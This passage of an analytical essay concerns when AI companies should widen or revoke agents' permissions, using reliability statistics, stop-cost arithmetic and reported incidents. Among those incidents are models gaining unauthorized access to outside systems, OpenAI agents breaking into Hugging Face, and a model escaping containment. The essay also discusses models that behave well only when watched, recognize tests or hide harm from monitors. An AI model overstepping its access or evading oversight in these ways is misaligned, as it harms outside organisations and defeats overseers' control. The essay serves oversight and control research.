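Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that work slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough. AI agents fit this exception better than aircraft do, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. But someone has to decide whether each result is right, which can take much longer than producing it. At ten minutes each, checking 3 million tasks would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Automated checks take much less labor,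 but they find only the kinds of failure that somebody wrote them to find.

One solution is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which a nuclear plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. After six weeks, the invented model's record could support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The guidelines are a good precedent for formal controls, but the separate mechanisms should be simple and as independent as possible of the system they protect. A second large AI model is not simple and may not be independent.

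### Whether the next tasks resemble the last ones

The rule of three works only if the tasks in the record are a fair sample of those to come. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. An operating system that is reliable at one site can be troublesome at another.

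Promotion makes this worse, because a company promotes an agent so that it can do work it hasn't done before. Suppose only 2,000 of the 40,000 tasks resembled the work at the next permission tier. The bound for that work would be 1 in 667, and the other 38,000 tasks would be weak evidence at best.

Repeated tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of different tasks. If the 40,000 tasks were 400 jobs done 100 times each, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given job, the company has only 400 independent results, and the bound is 1 in 133.

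### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record may contain failures that the checkers missed. If they catch a fraction *d* of all failures, the bound becomes

3/(*d* × *n*)

If checkers catch half of all failures and find none in 40,000 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. If they catch one in ten, the limit is about 1 in 1,300. Checkers may catch almost none of the harm that a model deliberately hides, and then even a very long clean record proves almost nothing about that kind of harm.

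Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a record can look better than the behavior it covers. In July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the company found a fourth incident in August. That incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

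For seven months, the record looked cleaner than it was. During that time METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible (METR, March 2026). It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict that record of public use, because it happened in a test with an earlier version. But METR might have weighed the record differently if anyone had known about the incident.

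Safeguards can also have gaps that produce no alerts. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of one chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a kind of automatic filter.

### Whether the agent stays the same

A hospital trainee who is allowed to work with less supervision is the same person who did the earlier work. Doctors, too, may behave better when a senior colleague is watching, but a trainee would have to keep that up for years, on night shifts and in front of many different people. A new AI model has at most a few weeks of history, and when the company replaces it, a different agent takes over the same job.

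Some of the old record may still be relevant, since the same people probably built the successor with similar methods. Littlewood and Strigini consider this argument for ordinary software. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and an observer had no earlier opinion about it, the expected chance that it will work next time is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a company whose last five models all proved safe would put the chance that the sixth is safe at 6/7, or about 86%. It would need 998 safe models to reach 99.9%. The rule assumes that each new product has the same chance of success, which is optimistic when each model is more capable than the last. A company could reasonably rely more on its record after a minor update than after a new generation, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

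In 2025 Anthropic argued that an assessment of one model's risk also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR (2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its August edition both include experience with prior models among the reasons for expecting little misalignment. Experience with prior models is fair evidence, but it is only a starting point for judging a new one.

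Even a single model may act differently when the stakes or the supervision change. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model behaves well under supervision but would cause serious harm without it. If such a model makes ordinary mistakes at the same rate as a safe one, both are equally likely to complete 40,000 supervised tasks cleanly, so a clean record leaves the chance at 1%. Ten million clean tasks wouldn't lower it either, so the rule of three doesn't apply to this risk.

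Some evidence suggests that models behave differently in unusual conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity challenges with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A record of ordinary coding work would have been a poor basis for predicting such a high rate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe models from several companies that covertly changed code or helped with fraud in high-stakes simulations. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in real work.

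Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret for the same reason. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 when the two organizations investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about the cause. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real work if it came from training, but may not if the models recognized the test. This was also METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March. METR thought that awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

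### The question a control evaluation answers

A control evaluation stages harmful attempts and counts how many the safeguards stop. The result doesn't depend on the model's good intentions, so unlike a clean record, it can address the 1% chance in the last example.

Testing safeguards with staged attempts is much faster than waiting for real ones. If the safeguards stop all of 300 staged attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share that would get through. If a model made a real attempt once in a million tasks, the company would need about 300 million tasks to see 300 attempts, which would take 1,250 years at 20,000 tasks a month.

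A bound of 1% on the chance that an attempt succeeds is useful only if the model can't keep trying. At that rate, a model that made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company withdraws the model's access the first time it catches an attempt, the risk stays close to 1%.

The evaluation also doesn't measure how likely the model is to mean harm. Suppose the company puts that at 5%, and the safeguards have a 1% chance of failing against such a model. The chance of serious harm is then

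0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000

That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a ruined experiment. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, and the company introduces six models a year, the risk of a catastrophe is about 0.3% a year. To reduce it much further, the company needs either better safeguards, with far more staged attempts to confirm that they work, or better evidence about the model's aims.

All of this assumes that the staged attempts are as good as real ones. The testers may overlook an approach that a capable model would find, and a model playing the attacker may do worse than it could. The result also does not apply to a more capable model, because no formula extends the 1% to a stronger attacker. A new test is needed even for the same model if it gets more access or the safeguards change. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on AI agents used inside leading companies,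 METR expected its finding to worsen within months as capabilities rose.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, combines these kinds of evidence for models in use up to July. Its section on misalignment makes an eight-claim argument, much like a safety case, and rates the risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is.

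Misalignment can affect a model's behaviour everywhere or only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, undetected form of the first kind. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Each reason on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

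Combining different kinds of evidence is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini think a good development record and a clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but they expect the gain to be modest. The gain is even smaller if one problem can undermine several kinds of evidence. For instance, models that recognize tests could distort both the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among its own report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

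In the report, Anthropic is more cautious about safeguards. If a model had undetected misalignment that affected all its behaviour, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned in this way. Anthropic has strong reasons to defend its controls, but it does not claim that they would be enough by themselves.

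In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than good safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

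The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. With more access, METR might have found better evidence of safety, or more problems.

Limited capability is a good reason to accept a low risk today, but that reason weakens with each more capable model. Capability is also becoming harder to measure. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning the models did too well for the tests to show how capable they were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found that they had plausibly already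 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Two of METR's earlier reviews also relied partly on what had happened after release. In March, METR cited weeks of public use. METR (May 2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported that conclusion, and used evidence gathered later. Such evidence is useful, but it arrives too late to help a company decide what a new model may do in its first week.

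### What would justify moving a model up

A company could start with the loss that the next tier makes possible and work back to the record it needs. Suppose it wants to let the invented model change shared code, the fourth tier of the ladder described earlier. The model has done 2,000 similar tasks without a known failure. The company has planted faults in some of its work, and the checkers caught 80% of them. The bound on the failure rate is then

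3/(0.8 × 2,000) ≈ 1 in 530

If each task is worth $200, this supports changes that would cost up to about $107,000 to fix. The company could open the tier only for code it can restore within that cost. It should keep the tier closed for changes to the software that monitors models, because a failure there could hide other failures and the loss has no clear limit.

Before the move, the company would need a control evaluation of this model with the access it is about to get. The record covers ordinary mistakes and the evaluation covers deliberate harm, so a good result in one doesn't make up for a poor result in the other. If a single successful attempt would do irreversible harm, the company also needs evidence about the model's aims, preferably from situations the model did not seem to recognize as tests. At present, it can get only a collection of partial evidence like that in Anthropic's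 report. For such tasks, I expect an honest assessment would conclude that the model should not be moved yet.

Moving the model to a higher tier also slows the growth of its record, because higher tiers are meant to reduce checking. If the company audits 5% of the model's 20,000 monthly tasks, it adds only 1,000 checked tasks a month. Alone, those tasks support a bound of 1 in 333. The company could check everything for the first few weeks at the new tier and then gradually reduce the share. The audits should be random and unannounced, so that the model can't easily behave well only when it will be checked.

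The permission should specify the model version, the kind of task and the safeguards that the evidence covered. When any of these changes, the permission should lapse until someone reviews the evidence again. A company that replaces its models every two months would therefore have to make a new decision at least six times a year.

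## Whether permissions are withdrawn when stopping is costly

A company loses little by letting a model's permissions lapse when it replaces the model. Withdrawing a permission halfway through a month of experiments is much more disruptive, because computing power sits idle and researchers wait while rivals carry on. The company can therefore revoke a permission in practice only if it can stop the agent in time and someone is willing to give the order while the evidence is still unclear.

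Building a way to stop a model is an engineering problem, and a company can measure how well it works. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds. It covers every job on the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and if the system goes down, the models stop too. But someone still has to decide to use it, and that decision might take a minute or three weeks.

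### What a stop is worth, and to whom

Suppose a monitor raises an alert that has a 1% chance of being real, and stopping work for a day costs the company $5 million. If the alert is real and work continues, the total harm will be $1 billion. The company would bear $100 million of this in repairs, legal costs and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. The company's own expected loss from carrying on is

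1% × $100 million = $1 million

This is less than the cost of stopping, so a company that considers only its own losses carries on. The expected loss for everyone together is

1% × $1 billion = $10 million

so stopping is the right decision.

Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real is greater than the cost of the stop divided by the harm it would prevent. In this example, the threshold is 5% for the company and 0.5% for everyone together. The company's interests conflict with other people's when the chance is between these two thresholds. The company would have to bear at least half of the harm to have a self-interested reason to stop for the 1% alert, which is one argument for legal duties.

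Even a company that accepted the lower threshold might struggle to keep to it. Stopping for 100 such alerts would cost $500 million and prevent, on average, one disaster costing $1 billion. That is worth the money, but about 99 of the stops would look like mistakes the next day, and an employee who had ordered several of them might hesitate to order another. If an alert like this came once a week and staff ignored every one, there would still be about a 60% chance of a year without a disaster, which would make ignoring the alerts look like good judgment.

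A short stop is easier to justify because half an hour costs about $104,000. If that is enough time to find out whether the alert is real, even the selfish company should stop, because stopping avoids an expected loss of $1 million.

### What OpenAI's staff decided

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, left an unusually detailed record of such decisions. While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it.

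| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet, against the rules | Work continued, and the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
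| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the test runs and investigated more widely |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

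Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. But OpenAI doesn't report that the drawbacks of stopping influenced the decision on 27 June. The staff may have misjudged the alert, because a cybersecurity test asks agents to attack things, so suspicious activity can look like an agent doing its job.

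On 5 July, by contrast, staff quickly withdrew permissions. They treated the problem mainly as a security fault in one service, fixed what they had found and let the tests resume two days later. So stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, if staff had restarted it on similar terms. A company needs rules for restarting as well as for stopping, and the people who apply them need to know what other teams have seen.

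### Safeguards that internal tests lacked

The July tests also ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses on its public products, including instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, filters that detect dangerous requests, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover the tests either. OpenAI later concluded that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, ChatGPT's normal setup could make the company's models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

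OpenAI has a good reason to switch off some safeguards in these tests, which it runs to find out how much harm a model could do. A filter that blocked attacks would make a dangerous model look weak. But this doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only watches needn't affect the score. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of advanced models and on its most advanced training runs because it thought those were the riskiest.

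Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, think the problem is wider. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a September briefing at which Chan said that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but didn't name any. He also suspected that the test results companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model.

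Two companies' own statements partly support Chan. Anthropic has said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Both companies' admissions concern tests, so they are weaker evidence about everyday internal work. OpenAI says it was already monitoring a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work before July. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Chan's claim may therefore be out of date as a description of OpenAI's monitoring.

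### How exceptions become normal

The stop-or-continue calculation depends on someone seeing a risk and deciding that avoiding it would sacrifice too much. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something less deliberate when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, although she had first suspected a decision of this kind.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the accident back to the early shuttle flights. The seals were not supposed to suffer any damage. When engineers found damage after a flight, they investigated it, explained it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again safely. When later flights brought more damage, they compared it with what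 they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. Most people involved followed NASA's rules, and each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind this kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People usually have some freedom in how they work. Managers press them to cut costs, and they naturally look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of what is safe, which is often hard to see until someone crosses it. Several layers of protection can hide the drift, because if people neglect one layer, the others usually prevent an accident.

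AI companies face the same kind of pressure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A team that skips monitoring for one urgent test saves that computing power, and if nothing goes wrong, the exception can spread to other teams, as the exemptions from permission tiers did in the earlier example.

The gap in OpenAI's monitoring probably didn't arise this way, since the company had never extended the monitoring to those tests. The weeks before the attack look more like Vaughan's account. Staff saw agents break a limit, found an explanation or made a repair, and carried on. The next violation was more serious. But the people who dealt with one violation didn't always know about the others, whereas NASA's engineers knew the history of the seals well. The shuttle programme took almost five years to reach its 25th flight, which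 was Challenger's last. An AI company can run 25 tests in a morning, so unsafe habits may form much faster.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI's response is evidence that a company will stop even when stopping is expensive. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service its models used to run code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

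OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that it is willing to stop than its pause in July, which arguably came only after its agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it. In August, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It did so because of what Astra might be able to do, and says the model had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

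OpenAI also changed its rules for alerts. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an unresolved doubt is enough to stop work, and staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong. On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew it. Some of those involved later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally expected proof that it was safe.

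The rule still depends on which alerts count as severe. The 27 June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if it had been in the top category. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August.

On 20 September, with the new arrangements in place, an internal research model again escaped its restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, OpenAI missed its limit by about two hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked.

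Afterwards OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI also decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training the model involved. Abandoning a run wastes the computing power already used on it, so this too suggests that the company will accept a substantial loss.

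### Where the computing power went

A company loses less by stopping work if it can use the freed resources elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a rare measurement of this. On 7 August the company introduced the extra restrictions on Astra. In the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other classes rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

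These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. If the total was 100 units, the change was roughly as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| Total | 100 | 97.8 |

OpenAI withdrew permission for more than half of its Astra-class work, and total computing fell by only about 2%. The measurement covers a single week, and much of the earlier Astra work had been testing security improvements, so another restriction might have a different effect.

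This should make companies more willing to withdraw permissions. In the invented example, a day's stop cost $5 million. If the company could recover 85% of that by giving the computing power to other projects, the stop would cost $750,000. Even the selfish company would then stop, because its expected loss from carrying on is $1 million. The real saving would be smaller, since the researchers had presumably put the computing power where they thought it was most useful. If the computing power were worth half as much in other projects, the stop would cost about $2.9 million, and the selfish company would carry on.

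The shift is less reassuring for someone who wants AI development as a whole to slow down, because most of the computing power went straight back into training other models. It also matters which models those were, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, not to Astra. OpenAI had locked away that research model's weights and required monitoring for training and tests in which models of Sol's capability or higher used tools, so the other work was safer than it had been in July. But restricting one class of models can move risk to another class with weaker rules.

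### What makes revocation credible

A promise to withdraw a permission is more believable if the company has decided in advance what will trigger the withdrawal. Before a run begins, managers don't have a month of results to lose, so they can calmly choose the 0.5% threshold or a simpler rule, such as pausing when staff can't rule out a severe alert. During the run, they would be weighing an uncertain danger against a definite delay.

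A company can also change its limits. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule, especially one written before anyone understood the models well. One way to allow this without making the rule worthless is to apply a looser limit only to runs that start after the change, so that a team can't loosen the limit to keep its current run going.

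Someone must also have the authority to enforce the limit, preferably someone who doesn't need the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a stronger arrangement in which four groups must all approve a potentially risky step and any of them can stop work in an emergency. According to the post, this would have prevented the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not veto.

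A veto is useful only while the person who holds it still considers the problem serious. It could plausibly have helped on the last evening, when the engineers objected, but it wouldn't have helped on the earlier flights, when they agreed that the damage was acceptable.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines require senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety documentation for a training run, and any one of them can stop the run. Before the review, a team member who did not write the documentation looks for weaknesses in its argument and prepares a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. This could help with the problem Vaughan identified, because it makes someone responsible for questioning what everyone else has accepted. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice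 when it published them.

To illustrate the effect of a veto with invented numbers, suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous run and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one.

| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers must object | 65% | 3% |
| One objection is enough | 94% | 27% |

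The veto stops many more of the dangerous runs, but also about a quarter of the safe ones. A company that finds this too expensive may press reviewers not to use it. It would do better to resolve objections quickly, so that a mistaken veto delays work by a day rather than a month. The reviewers are also unlikely to be fully independent. Two of the three roles that 卜 lists are research jobs, and people who work closely together may overlook the same things.

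Incentives matter as well as authority. The guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety in performance reviews, which gives that leader more reason to act on a danger. If 99 stops in 100 turn out to be unnecessary, the company shouldn't penalize whoever is on call at night for ordering an unnecessary one. It could also charge the cost of a stop to a central budget so that the affected team has less reason to complain.

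The company also needs to rehearse stops. The failure on 20 September would have been much less serious in a drill. If a day's stop costs $5 million, a ten-minute rehearsal costs about $35,000. Thirty successful rehearsals would cost about $1 million and, by the rule of three, support a failure rate below 10%. That is still a fairly weak guarantee, so staff also need a second way to stop a run, and someone has to check that the run has ended. Some drills should be unannounced and begin with a staged alert, because a drill that begins with an order to stop tests the equipment but not whether the person on call will give the order.

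Finally, the company needs a workable fallback. A hospital can suspend a surgeon more easily if another surgeon can take over that afternoon. For an AI company, the fallback could be an older model with a better-understood record, or a copy of the training run saved an hour earlier, so stopping doesn't destroy a week's work. Under the September guidelines, a run would pause automatically if an alert went unacknowledged for too long. That is much easier to accept when the team knows it can resume where it left off.

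Fallbacks get harder to maintain as a company delegates more. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. One team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments because agents had become so good at solving technical problems. If OpenAI had to stop its agents for a week, its researchers would need that help again. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a general stop could weaken its defences when it most needs them.

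Greater dependence also makes each decision to stop harder. If the cost of a day's stop in the invented example rises from $5 million to $20 million, the company's threshold for stopping rises from 5% to 20%, even though the alerts are just as dangerous. A company could guard against this by estimating the cost of a stop each time it considers widening an agent's permissions. If the agent's work has become too valuable to interrupt, the company should pay for a fallback before widening them.

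## Whether oversight keeps up when AI does most of the research

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can decide to stop an agent. A company can add agents as fast as it can add computing power, but its reviewers have no more hours in the day. Monitoring, audits and approvals could all stay in place while people carefully check a smaller and smaller share of the work.

### How fast the work is growing

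By OpenAI's count, its agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human work in mid-August 2026. eWeek calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this comes to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. Until June, according to OpenAI, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

An agent-hour is an awkward unit because an agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend an hour waiting for an experiment to finish. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much of the research agents do, but it gives a rough idea of how much activity there is to supervise.

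People were still closely involved in the agents' work. OpenAI reported in November that over the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents needed less help with shorter tasks as the year went on. By OpenAI's count, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

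A researcher who redirects an agent halfway through a task has to read some of its work, and learns where it tends to go wrong. When agents finish tasks alone, the company saves time but loses this check. As agents do this more often, formal controls have to replace this incidental supervision as well as deliberate supervision.

OpenAI's success rates for January to July also leave out some of the tasks that matter most for oversight. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. People would probably find many of these hard to judge too.

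METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are also improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main index grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Much of its reasoning is not public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

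Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough estimate of how much more. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *K*. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

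√(*L* × *K*)

If *K* stays the same, *L* has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that *L* has to grow roughly tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment, and she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve.

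Suppose a senior researcher reviews a colleague's work every two weeks. If research became ten times faster, each meeting would have to cover what used to take 100 working days, or about five months.

This may overstate what agents can do on real projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts of how long a task agents can complete with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, people still have a larger part in the work than the benchmarks imply, and companies have more time to improve their oversight.

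Companies may not know how much time they have, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR in November, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company that can't tell how capable a model is will have trouble deciding how much checking the model's work needs.

### How much a reviewer can cover

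Suppose a researcher spends 1.6 hours a day, a fifth of her time, checking what her agents have done. At the August ratio, each minute of review covers

24.8 ÷ 1.6 = 15.5 minutes of agent work

If agent labour quadruples and her reviewing time stays the same, each minute of review will cover 62 minutes of agent labour. To get back to 15.5 minutes, she would have to review for 6.4 hours a day, leaving 1.6 hours for everything else.

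Agent labour could quadruple quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, at list prices, in mid-August and $2,400 about two months later, in October. Some of that increase may reflect more expensive models rather than more work.

How much review an hour of agent work needs depends on the task. A minute may be plenty if the agent spent the hour making a program faster and automated tests confirm that the program still gives the same results. But if the agent spent the hour deciding what an ambiguous experiment means, the reviewer may need as long as the agent did.

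The table shows the researcher's chances of finding at least one example of a fault if she picks tasks at random and recognizes a fault whenever she sees one. It assumes that every thorough check takes as long as the original task, so she can fully check 1 task in 15.5 now and 1 in 62 after the increase.

| Number of tasks with the fault | 1 task in 15.5 checked | 1 task in 62 checked |
|---|---|---|
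| 1 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 49% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 80% |

Even after the increase, she would probably find a bad habit that affected 100 tasks, such as leaving crashed runs out of summaries. She would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage, as she probably would have before. The increase matters most for faults that occur only a few times.

Random audits were therefore never a good defence against rare, serious harm. A company has to guard against such harm with measures that don't take up reviewers' time, such as isolation and hard spending limits. It can also assign reviewers to the riskiest tasks instead of choosing tasks at random. That helps if the company knows which tasks are risky, although a few random checks are still useful for finding tasks whose risk it misjudged.

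### How many alerts are real

A monitoring system can examine everything the agents do, which a person can't. But people have to deal with its alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches all 10, and it wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of the harmless actions. The number of false alerts is

999,990 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,000

and the share of alerts that are real is

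10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Even with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, 99 of every 100 alerts are false because almost all of the actions are harmless. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs 21 people working full-time. If its agents take four times as many actions, it needs 84.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the false alarm rate falls to 1 in 100,000, but the monitor catches only half of the harmful actions. It would raise about 15 alerts a day, 5 of them real. One person could investigate them all in a morning, but the monitor would miss another 5 harmful actions each day.

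A second monitor that rechecks the first one's alerts is a better compromise. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and discards 95% of the false ones, staff get about 59 alerts, of which 9 are real. Reviewing them takes about ten hours, so two people could do it. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is least likely when both are similar AI models.

When few alerts are real, people may also check each one less carefully. Someone who has investigated 200 alerts and found two real ones may spend less than ten minutes on the next. Stopping work after any one alert also becomes harder to justify, although a short pause can still be worthwhile.

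### A company that doubled its output

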